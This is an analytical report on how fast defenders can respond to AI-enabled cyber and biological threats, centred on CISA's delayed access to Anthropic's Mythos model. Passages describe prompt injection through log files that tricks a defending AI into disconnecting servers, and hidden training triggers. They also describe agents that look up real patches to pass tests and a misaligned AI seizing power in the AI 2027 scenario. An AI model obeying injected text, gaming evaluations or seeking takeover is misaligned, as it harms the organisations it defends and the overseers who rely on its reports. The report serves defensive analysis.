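CISA knew about Anthropic's Mythos model from the start. A company official said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's risks and benefits. But CISA was not among the organisations that received it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Unauthorised users did gain access in April, through a contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

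Other civilian agencies were in a similar position. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* quotes one person as saying that many agencies' technology chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the new models. Another complained that nobody in government had briefed them. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reported that when CISA finally got full access in June, the White House had still not set clear parameters for using the model. Officials had discussed having CISA scan the networks of all federal agencies, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

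CISA then moved fairly quickly. By 6 July its Attack Surface Evaluation team was searching government code and had found many flaws, according to two people cited in Reuters' *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*. Reuters could not establish how serious the flaws were. If the team had received the model on 7 April and worked at the same speed, it might have reached this point in early May.

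The rest of the government was still organising itself in the autumn. In October, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*, the council of federal security chiefs had just set up a working group on how to govern AI in security work. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, warned that agencies no longer had the "luxury of time" to react after an incident. On 30 November, 237 days after Anthropic's announcement, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents, some at federal agencies, in which attackers used AI agents. CISA did not give a number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, but it said the attackers were using familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, only faster and on more targets.

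### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out early in 2026 while renegotiating a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon considered those terms too vague, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied to foreign companies suspected of helping spies.

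It did so under two different laws, which is why the courts have reached opposite results. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) sets out the two cases:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) |
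| Main ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, had already blocked the blacklisting in March. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August she found it was "unlawful retaliation". In her view, the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its own model.

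The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make Claude refuse work the military needed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

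Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably hear the case anyway, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

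None of this legally prevented CISA from using Mythos. The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own work and its contractors' work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos in April, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had to wait until June. If the designation had been the main obstacle, CISA should have had the model before the NSA.

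The quarrel probably held CISA back through politics instead. The White House budget office had told agencies not to use Anthropic, and when they asked about Mythos in April, it said it was looking into the matter. One official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" about hacking to win friends in government, while another said every agency except the Pentagon wanted its products. By late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. A source in Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* described the guidance as a way to "save face".

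The White House's cyber office was also involved, though accounts of its role differ. One of Defense One's sources said there was a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. Another said the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. That source also pointed out that agencies would still have to check each flaw the model reported and decide what to do about it.

### Staff cuts, rules and the developer's caution

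CISA was also short of staff, having lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. The president's budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more posts. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), a source familiar with Trump's thinking attributed his hostility towards the agency to its former director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The administration also wanted to move cyber policy to the White House and hand some programmes to state and local governments. By May the administration seemed to be changing course, since CISA's acting director told staff the agency planned to hire.

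It is unclear whether these cuts delayed CISA's access, but they left the agency with fewer people to use the model or help others use it. CISA would normally have worked out how a tool like Mythos could help water companies and gas suppliers, but it had fewer resources to do so. The Senate had also left the nominee to lead the agency waiting more than a year for confirmation (Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*).

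Procurement rules can cause similar delays even without a dispute. On 26 June 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned civilian agencies from using products of the Chinese company DeepSeek, under the same supply-chain law that the D.C. Circuit considered. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, an agency that wants an exception must ask 60 days in advance. CISA waited almost exactly that long for Mythos. The department fears that data sent to DeepSeek will end up in China. That is a good reason to avoid the company's own service, but a weaker reason to avoid running its open-weight model on an agency's own machines. Attackers face no such rule, and those behind the PaperCut campaign used a DeepSeek model.

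Anthropic's caution also left out many defenders. Companies that protect critical infrastructure were underrepresented among the first recipients. By June, Anthropic had expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which is still a tiny share of those that need defending. Its motive was reasonable, because the model could leak from any new recipient, as the unauthorised access in April showed. Giving a model to more defenders makes the buffer more useful but may also shorten it.

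Then, in June, the government cited national security to impose export controls on Anthropic's newest models and demanded that the company stop foreigners from using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic pulled both models back. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. An American official said that the NSA staff who test the government's own networks by attacking them had lost access because their permission came through Glasswing. The government presumably didn't intend the export controls to block them.

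### How much of the buffer was left

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated how far attackers who rely on open-weight models lag behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. CISA's wait would have used up about a third of that time. Other estimates leave less room:

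| Estimate | Lag of open-weight models | Share taken up by a 64-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 30–35% |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 30–52% |
| Sebastian Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 69% |
| Sebastian Raschka, general ability, 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 100% |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in cyber ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier, which was 6–10 months through most of 2025, has narrowed. AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking problems and several simulated company networks. On the short problems, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. On the networks, which require a long series of steps, it performed like a model almost seven months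 older. The networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so these results do not show how the models would do against a well-defended company.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general ability. On the day the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched one Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. It is probably further behind at hacking, because Moonshot deliberately left cyber-related data out of its training. In Moonshot's own test, reported in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a version trained with that data. The next developer may not leave such data out.

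For Mythos itself, the buffer has been longer than these averages suggest. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview scored 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. So on 23 October, 199 days after the announcement, the best open-weight model still had not caught up. But the margin is small, and some of the scores come from only a few tests. Some evaluators also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Glasswing's participants received, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

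Other tests suggest the lead is less secure. In July, American and British testers ran Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In November, the testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of its objectives in two simulated break-ins. A restricted OpenAI model achieved 81% but cost several times as much to run, Mediafax reports.

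An attacker does not need to match Mythos to do harm. The PaperCut campaign began less than five months after Mythos was announced and compromised hundreds of organisations with a weaker model. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that arguing about who may use Mythos has become pointless. That goes too far, since defenders can use a few months' lead to fix their systems, but it is a fair warning against treating that lead as a period of safety. A hostile state with its own advanced models may not have to wait at all.

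Defenders also need time to act on what a model finds. Suppose an agency waits 64 days for the model, then spends 26 days looking for flaws, about as long as CISA had been using Mythos when Reuters reported on the audit. If repairs take another 43 days, Verizon's median for flaws that attackers are known to use, the agency would finish on day 133. That is 50 days early if the buffer lasts six months, but 11 days late if it lasts four. With the model from the first day, the agency would finish on day 69. Half of organisations take longer than the median to make repairs, so many would miss the four-month deadline by more than 11 days.

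CISA, which waited nine weeks, is only one agency. Federal offices benefited whenever Microsoft or another Glasswing member fixed its own products, whether or not CISA had the model. They could also use another model, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and scored only three points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. But most hospitals and water companies still did not have Mythos when CISA's wait ended.

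### An unusual quarrel or an ordinary delay

Britain's experience suggests that much of the wait was avoidable. By the time Axios reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, the NSA's British counterparts had said they could also use it, through AISI. The main counterpart, GCHQ, includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which does much of what CISA does. AISI has tested the cyber abilities of advanced models since 2023, so Britain already had a body whose job was to get early access to them. Britain also had no public feud with the developer. However, the British agencies have not said how widely they used Mythos, and testing a model is much easier than scanning a whole government's networks with it.

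The nine-week American quarrel was extraordinary in its details, but disputes over government technology often last far longer. In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, alleging that Trump had interfered because he disliked its founder, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 and signed a replacement with four companies in December 2022, more than three years after the original award.

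The feud probably explains why CISA got Mythos later than its British equivalent, but an agency following ordinary American procedures might well have waited just as long. CISA could avoid most of that wait with a standing agreement to receive each new model on the same day as other defenders. The agreement would have to bind the White House as well as the developer, because the NSA's analysts lost access to Mythos 5 in June under the government's own export controls.

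## Which delays AI could remove

Defenders with strong AI might act far faster than past defenders did. The governments that hesitated over COVID-19 had no capable AI to consult, and most organisations that take weeks to install a patch still do much of the work by hand. But AI can shorten a delay only if the time is spent on work that AI can do, such as reading computer logs or writing software. It can do much less when a vaccine trial is waiting for volunteers to catch the disease, or when a minister has the evidence and still doesn't want to act.

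### Buterin's argument for a fast defence

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030, lets them spread quietly until almost everyone is infected, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the scenario's pace of progress for the sake of argument but disputed this ending. He objected that the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

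He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with "sensors and lamps and filters" by then. He guessed that better air would cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling infected people at once would cut it threefold, and strengthening immune systems would cut it by a factor of 1.5, for an 18-fold reduction in total. Someone with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune, so with all three measures each patient would infect fewer than one and the outbreak would die out. However, multiplying the factors assumes that the measures don't overlap, but if a patient already stays home after a positive test, filters at the office don't further reduce the spread from that patient.

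Buterin is equally hopeful about software. An AI that finds flaws helps attackers most when nobody else has one. If every developer has one too, they can remove flaws before releasing a program, leaving attackers little to exploit. He expects some flaws to survive in unimportant software and in programs whose owners have trouble saying exactly what they want. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts, and part of his evidence is a trend in error rates that he got from an AI research tool.

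His defence also depends on three conditions. Local authorities, rather than the leading AI, must control physical security. The leading AI must not be able to hack and disable everyone's defences at once. And people must still want to defend themselves, which they may not if the AI controls what they read and hear.

Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he does not promise defenders a clean victory. The same risk of failure might deter a head of government, who has a lot to lose, but probably not a doomsday cult.

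### Lead times, factories and foresight

Kokotajlo posted the essay on the forum LessWrong and replied to it in the comments. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could counter any particular strategy quickly enough. But he feared that a rival six months behind would lose anyway, because the stronger AI could think of something the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had trustworthy AI. He doubted this too, because he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months.

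Much of this pessimism is about misalignment and applies only partly to misuse. This report assumes that defenders have aligned AI, and they probably have the lead over a cult using an open-weight model. Kokotajlo's worry applies mainly to misuse by someone at the top of a leading AI company, who might have a better model than any government.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that a six-month lag seemed fine, because both a takeover and the rollout of physical defences would take years. This is a good answer if the attacker needs an army of robots, since other people can see the factories being built and build their own. But it works poorly for an attacker who needs only a laboratory or some rented servers, because then only the defenders have to install equipment in millions of buildings.

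Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, questioned the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI, though he said in the same discussion that he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He noted that chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, and asked where the AI was to talk them out again and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after COVID-19, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defences before the next disaster.

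These examples are selective, since Taiwan and South Korea prepared after their earlier outbreaks and it helped them in 2020. But Yudkowsky's point applies to the weakest step in Buterin's argument, the assumption that people would tell a second-best AI to install the defenses it could install. Germicidal lamps and good air filters already exist, and most offices and schools have not installed them.

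### Why attackers can adopt AI sooner

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is transformative in the way electricity was. They expect its economic effects to arrive slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before they benefit much from a new capability.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that attackers can skip this slow process. A criminal can download a model and use it that evening, while a hospital's security chief has to find the money, check that the tool will not leak patients' records, and train the night staff. CISA's wait for Mythos was an extreme example of such a delay.

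Defenders also lack standard methods for checking the quality of AI security tools, which Bengio and colleagues say makes the tools hard to adopt in sectors where reliability is essential. A power company cannot install a tool that might switch off a substation by mistake, whereas a criminal whose tool crashes one target in ten can move on to the next. Governments could write such standards before an emergency so that companies could adopt the tools sooner.

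The asymmetry is greatest for attacks that need only computers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack still has to get materials and equipment, and needs practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions.

Their own remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They would bring AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids, pay experts to report flaws beyond those in tech companies' products, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting AI models, which they think would gain a few months at most. They note that programs that search for software flaws much faster than any person have been free for years and became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When the internet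 was new, for example, 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, and they call the record so far "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local bodies to act on what they are told. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, which is much easier than getting every water company to test its pumps. So resilience would give defenders more time in an attack, but building it depends on the same slow institutions.

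Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that analysis should start with such bottlenecks. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, researchers should ask whether computer simulations could replace part of a trial, or whether regulators could work differently. This is more useful than assuming that a superintelligence will remove the delay or that the delay is permanent.

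### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of fully automated repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the teams' code and the organisers' records. For the scored tasks, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects. They wrote most of the flaws specially, so that language models could not have memorised the fixes. Each team received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use, and its system then ran for about 143 hours without human help. A good patch earned up to six points, proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, and late answers earned fewer points.

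Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final they submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for such flaws.

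Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw reported through Project Glasswing, about 450 times as long as the 45 minutes a system took to submit a patch. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 45 minutes exclude anything that happens after submission, and the two weeks include time when the maintainer was busy with other reports.

The competition was not exceptionally hard. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary automated testing could detect 34 of the 63 flaws, and that a very simple repair agent could fix 31. They attribute most of the gap in teams' scores to whether their systems kept running. Two strong teams' systems stalled partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. A company relying on such a system might learn only after an attack that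 the system had stopped working days earlier.

### Patches that only look right

Newer models score much higher on repair tests, but the tests are sometimes too easy. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in an earlier benchmark for at most $5 each. The paper gives reasons to doubt that this shows real skill. The flaws were already public, so the model may have remembered the developers' patches. Each task also checked only one malicious input, and a patch can block that input while leaving the flaw in place.

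Researchers at Northwestern University used a stricter test, described in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). They ran AI-written patches for 112 real security bugs in 84 open-source projects against the tests that the maintainers had written for the genuine fix. Patches from the newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61%. For one bug in the programming language PHP, a typical bad patch stopped the crash by rejecting any input that looked unusual, which also broke things PHP is supposed to do. The researchers call a patch that merely hides a flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people will think they are safe.

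The 61% may rise if the people using the AI prepare better. Telling the AI how to build and test the code raised its success on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. But some agents looked up the real patch when the researchers left internet access on, and a test that didn't check for this would have overstated their skill.

AI models did worse on harder problems in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password software company 1Password. They asked two leading models to patch six serious and complex flaws, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. The team concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to hide a flaw, add a new one or change what a program does than to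 fix the problem. Six flaws are a small sample, and models released since then may do better.

People therefore still have to check the patches, and checking a patch can take longer than writing it. When Zhang and colleagues ran their simple repair agent on the competition's flaws, they spent $222 on the language model and one person-week reviewing its patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that the competition's winners checked all 630 patches from a later test by hand, because a patch can pass every automatic check without correctly fixing the flaw.

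Firefox is the best example of what a well-staffed organisation can do with AI. Its developer, Mozilla, shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mythos and other models with helping to find the bugs, and says that a few months earlier most AI-written bug reports had been "unwanted slop". But few hospitals have any of Mozilla's advantages, which are paid engineers, control over when patches are released, and a browser that normally updates itself.

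### Finding and removing intruders

AI already saves some time in ordinary security work. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees says a language model there handles "impossible traveler" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Other staff use models to summarise reports about new threats or to draft their own.

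AI can also plan a response quickly. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action plan. That is much faster than calling a meeting, though in the PaperCut campaign the attackers' agents sometimes took over a whole network in five minutes. The paper also reports shorter recovery times with its agent than with general-purpose models. However, it measured these times in simulated units, counting one per action and adding a penalty for steps that another language model judged superfluous, so the results do not show how many hours a real company would save.

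The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) mentions a defence agent that matched the best specially trained program in a simulated network called CAGE-2. The agent did this without retraining, which matters because few companies could afford to train a new defender for each network.

The hardest part is finding an intruder who has not set off an alarm. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten cloud computers that had been broken into. Each model received a copy of the disk and the security software's alerts, and had to report what was wrong and plan the repairs. The models reliably dealt with problems that the alerts pointed to but struggled to find silent intrusions, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine. This matters because one overlooked back door can let an intruder return. For now, AI probably speeds up detection most where detection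 was already fairly quick, and least against spies like those behind BRICKSTORM.

### Why faster detection is not enough

Suppose a defender needs 14 days to detect an attack, seven to decide on a response and 30 to put the remedy in place, for a total of 51 days. The 14 days match Mandiant's latest median for computer intrusions, and the other two figures are illustrative. If AI makes detection ten times faster, cutting it to 1.4 days, the total falls by about a quarter, to 38.4 days.

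| What becomes ten times faster | Total (days) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 | |
| Detection | 38.4 | 25% |
| Decision | 44.7 | 12% |
| Deployment | 24 | 53% |
| Detection and decision | 32.1 | 37% |
| All three | 5.1 | 90% |

Computer engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law. If a stage takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

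of the old one. Detection takes up 14 of the 51 days, or 27%, so even instant detection could not save more than 27%.

Cutting response time by a quarter can still be valuable. If an outbreak doubles every three days, responding 12.6 days sooner means facing an outbreak about one-eighteenth the size. If the harm window is 40 days, the defender succeeds only with the faster alarm. A faster alarm can't help when the window is 30 days, because deployment alone takes that long.

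Attackers may speed up more than defenders do, because only defenders have to wait for other organisations to adopt AI. Suppose an attack takes 60 days to cause irreversible harm and the defender takes 51 days to respond, leaving nine days to spare. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 35 days but the defender's only to 38.4, the defender finishes 3.4 days late.

### What depends on people, factories and consent

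Each stage contains some work that AI can do quickly and some that it cannot.

| Stage | What AI can speed up | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an intruder | Reading logs, sorting alerts | Monitoring equipment that nobody watches yet |
| Detecting a disease | Searching genetic sequences | Collecting samples, examining patients |
| Deciding | Forecasts, comparing options | Political agreement, fear of blame |
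| Repairing software | Writing and testing patches | Reviewers, suppliers, permission to switch systems off |
| Supplying a vaccine | Designing it, planning production | Trials, factories, people's willingness to take it |

The longest delay in fixing software often comes after the fix is written. In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, Agarwal describes two 2026 cases that CISA coordinated. In both, maintainers began fixing the source code within a day, but the public advisories came seven and 11 weeks later. One project never issued a numbered release containing the fix. An AI that wrote the fixes instantly would have saved at most a day or so in either case. Agarwal suggests that customers use their purchasing contracts to make suppliers say which product versions contain each fix, a change that could save weeks without AI.

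Better models do not yet seem to have made organisations quicker at repairs. GitLab's *Security at machine speed* (2026) notes that, in Verizon's latest figures, organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to use, up from 32 the year before. GitLab sells AI tools for writing and testing software, but it says that a generated patch still needs testing, review and approval before it reaches customers.

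Vaccines have the same problem in a more extreme form. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two days to design and another 340 to reach authorisation, so instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time. To save months, AI would have to help with the trials, for instance by finding suitable volunteers faster or predicting which doses are likely to be safe. Researchers could also deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease, but this needs the volunteers' consent and a regulator willing to accept the results.

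Buterin expects a robot economy to produce defensive equipment locally and in huge quantities. If he is right, manufacturing will stop being a bottleneck, though someone has to build the robots first. Until then, AI can help factories plan production and find substitutes for scarce materials, but construction and deliveries will still take months. A government that wants equipment sooner would do better to build spare manufacturing capacity before an attack.

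Consent may be harder to speed up than production. People can refuse a vaccine, parents may object to lamps in classrooms, and a hospital can refuse to switch off a scanner. AI could answer their questions patiently and at any hour, which would probably help. It could also manipulate them into agreeing, but a society that allowed this would lose some of what it was trying to protect.

### Letting AI make the decision

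Decision latency is the one delay that AI could almost eliminate, because defenders could let the AI decide. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that many security teams are already exploring a step in this direction by connecting AI agents to the systems they use to write and release software, so that the agents can find and fix flaws automatically. An instant decision saves only seven days in the 51-day example, but it may be the only decision that comes in time against an attacker who needs five minutes.

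The main drawback of automatic disconnection is false alarms. Suppose an AI watches 10,000 computers and each day wrongly judges one healthy machine in 1,000 to be infected. It will cut off ten healthy machines a day, or about 300 a month. If it also catches one real intrusion a month, only one alarm in 301 is genuine. By the rule for acting on uncertain warnings, automatic disconnection is then worthwhile only if the extra harm from letting a real intrusion continue until a person checks is at least 300 times the harm from cutting off a healthy machine. If disconnecting a laptop loses its owner $50 of work, the extra harm from waiting has to be at least $15,000, which is plausible. If disconnecting a hospital server cancels $100,000 worth of operations, it has to be at least $30 million.

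Attackers can also exploit an AI that has the power to act. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI will read. An intruder could leave text in a log file that tells the defending AI to ignore a stolen account, or that claims the company's main server is infected. If the AI has permission to disconnect servers, the intruder may be able to trick it into disconnecting the main one. Someone who tampered with a model during training might even plant a hidden trigger, though researchers disagree about how feasible this is.

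Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. If a thousand hospitals use one model and it mistakes a routine update for an attack, all of them could lose their servers within minutes, much as CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024. Using models from several companies would reduce this risk, though each model would need its own testing. Buterin likewise warns against governments all depending on one supplier for their physical security.

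Large public decisions are a poor fit for delegation to AI. An AI could recommend closing schools within minutes of receiving the data, but parents and teachers would have to comply with the decision, and they could not hold the AI accountable through elections.

Letting AI act on its own is more promising for inexpensive, reversible steps. A government could let an AI order extra test kits, ask airports for more wastewater samples or alert every hospital laboratory, since a false alarm would do little harm. A company could let an AI block a suspicious machine's traffic for an hour while the AI phones the person on duty, but it would also have to decide in advance what the AI should do if nobody answers within that hour.

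## When a late response would be catastrophic

Late responses to attacks have usually been damaging but not catastrophic. The SolarWinds intruders spent months inside federal networks, and the WannaCry worm reached English hospitals two months after Microsoft issued the patch that would have stopped it, yet the agencies and hospitals recovered. Whether slow defenders would also survive an attack by people with much better AI depends on why the agencies and hospitals survived these attacks.

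### Damage, mass death and decisive advantage

Suppose a government responds a month late to each of three attacks. In the first, criminals encrypt a hospital chain's records. Doctors cancel operations and some patients come to harm, but technicians can still rebuild the servers, so the delay causes about a month of disruption. In the second, terrorists release a virus, and infections double every three days, so after a month the outbreak is about a thousand times larger. The government can still protect people who are not infected, but many others will die whatever it does. In the third, a general uses AI to take over the army, the broadcasters and the main data centres, and after a month there may be no government left to respond.

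The general has a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to give him lasting control over everyone else. Such a takeover need not kill anyone at first, and people may not recognise it as an attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that people who controlled an AGI could take power covertly, or manipulate populations into willingly accepting them as leaders. The survivors of a pandemic can argue about what went wrong and prepare for the next one, but people living under a ruler with a decisive advantage can do so only if the ruler lets them.

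Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view in his title. He argues that people willing to seize power are more likely than average to be cruel or vengeful, whereas developers train AI systems to be kind and can monitor them closely. On the other side, he says that an AI that seized power would have shown that much of its training had failed, and that a human ruler who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat people. The essay is a rough research note, but if he is right, people who worry less about misuse than about AI takeover have to argue that misuse is less likely to succeed, rather than less harmful. Its chance of success depends partly on how fast defenders respond.

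### Why slow defenders have usually survived

The Japanese police were slow to stop the cult Aum Shinrikyo. In June 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police first suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the victims. They raided the cult's buildings only after it attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later and killed 14 more people. The death toll stayed fairly low because the sarin was impure, the cult's way of releasing it was crude, and a poisoned passenger could not start a chain of new cases.

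Many attackers also have reasons to limit the harm they do. Extortionists need victims who can pay, and spies need networks that still work. Even the Binance theft mostly moved money from one owner to another.

Finally, victims have usually had working equipment and outside help to recover with. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. During the COVID-19 pandemic, farms, power stations and vaccine factories kept running while millions of people died.

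### What would break the pattern

Aum Shinrikyo's members had to release more sarin for each new group of victims. But a contagious disease or a computer worm spreads without further effort from the attacker, so arresting the culprits does not stop the harm.

Simultaneous attacks can overwhelm defenders who could easily handle each one alone. Suppose a country has enough specialists to rebuild 20 hospital networks at a time, and each takes ten days. If attackers hit 20 hospitals, all of them are working again in ten days. If attackers hit 400 at once, the last hospitals wait 200 days. Human hackers rarely have enough people for an attack on that scale, but AI agents could do the work.

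Attackers can also disable the systems that defenders need to respond. The hackers in Ukraine flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report the power cut, and wiped some of the computers that operators needed. In 2017, the NotPetya worm wiped almost all of the shipping company Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that keep track of who may log in to what. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk used its data to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Without that copy, recovery would probably have taken far longer.

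Relying on AI also makes defenders vulnerable to losing it. If an attacker can switch off the data centres that run the AI, or corrupt the model, these defenders may respond more slowly than defenders who never had AI, because they will have fewer people who remember how to do the work without it.

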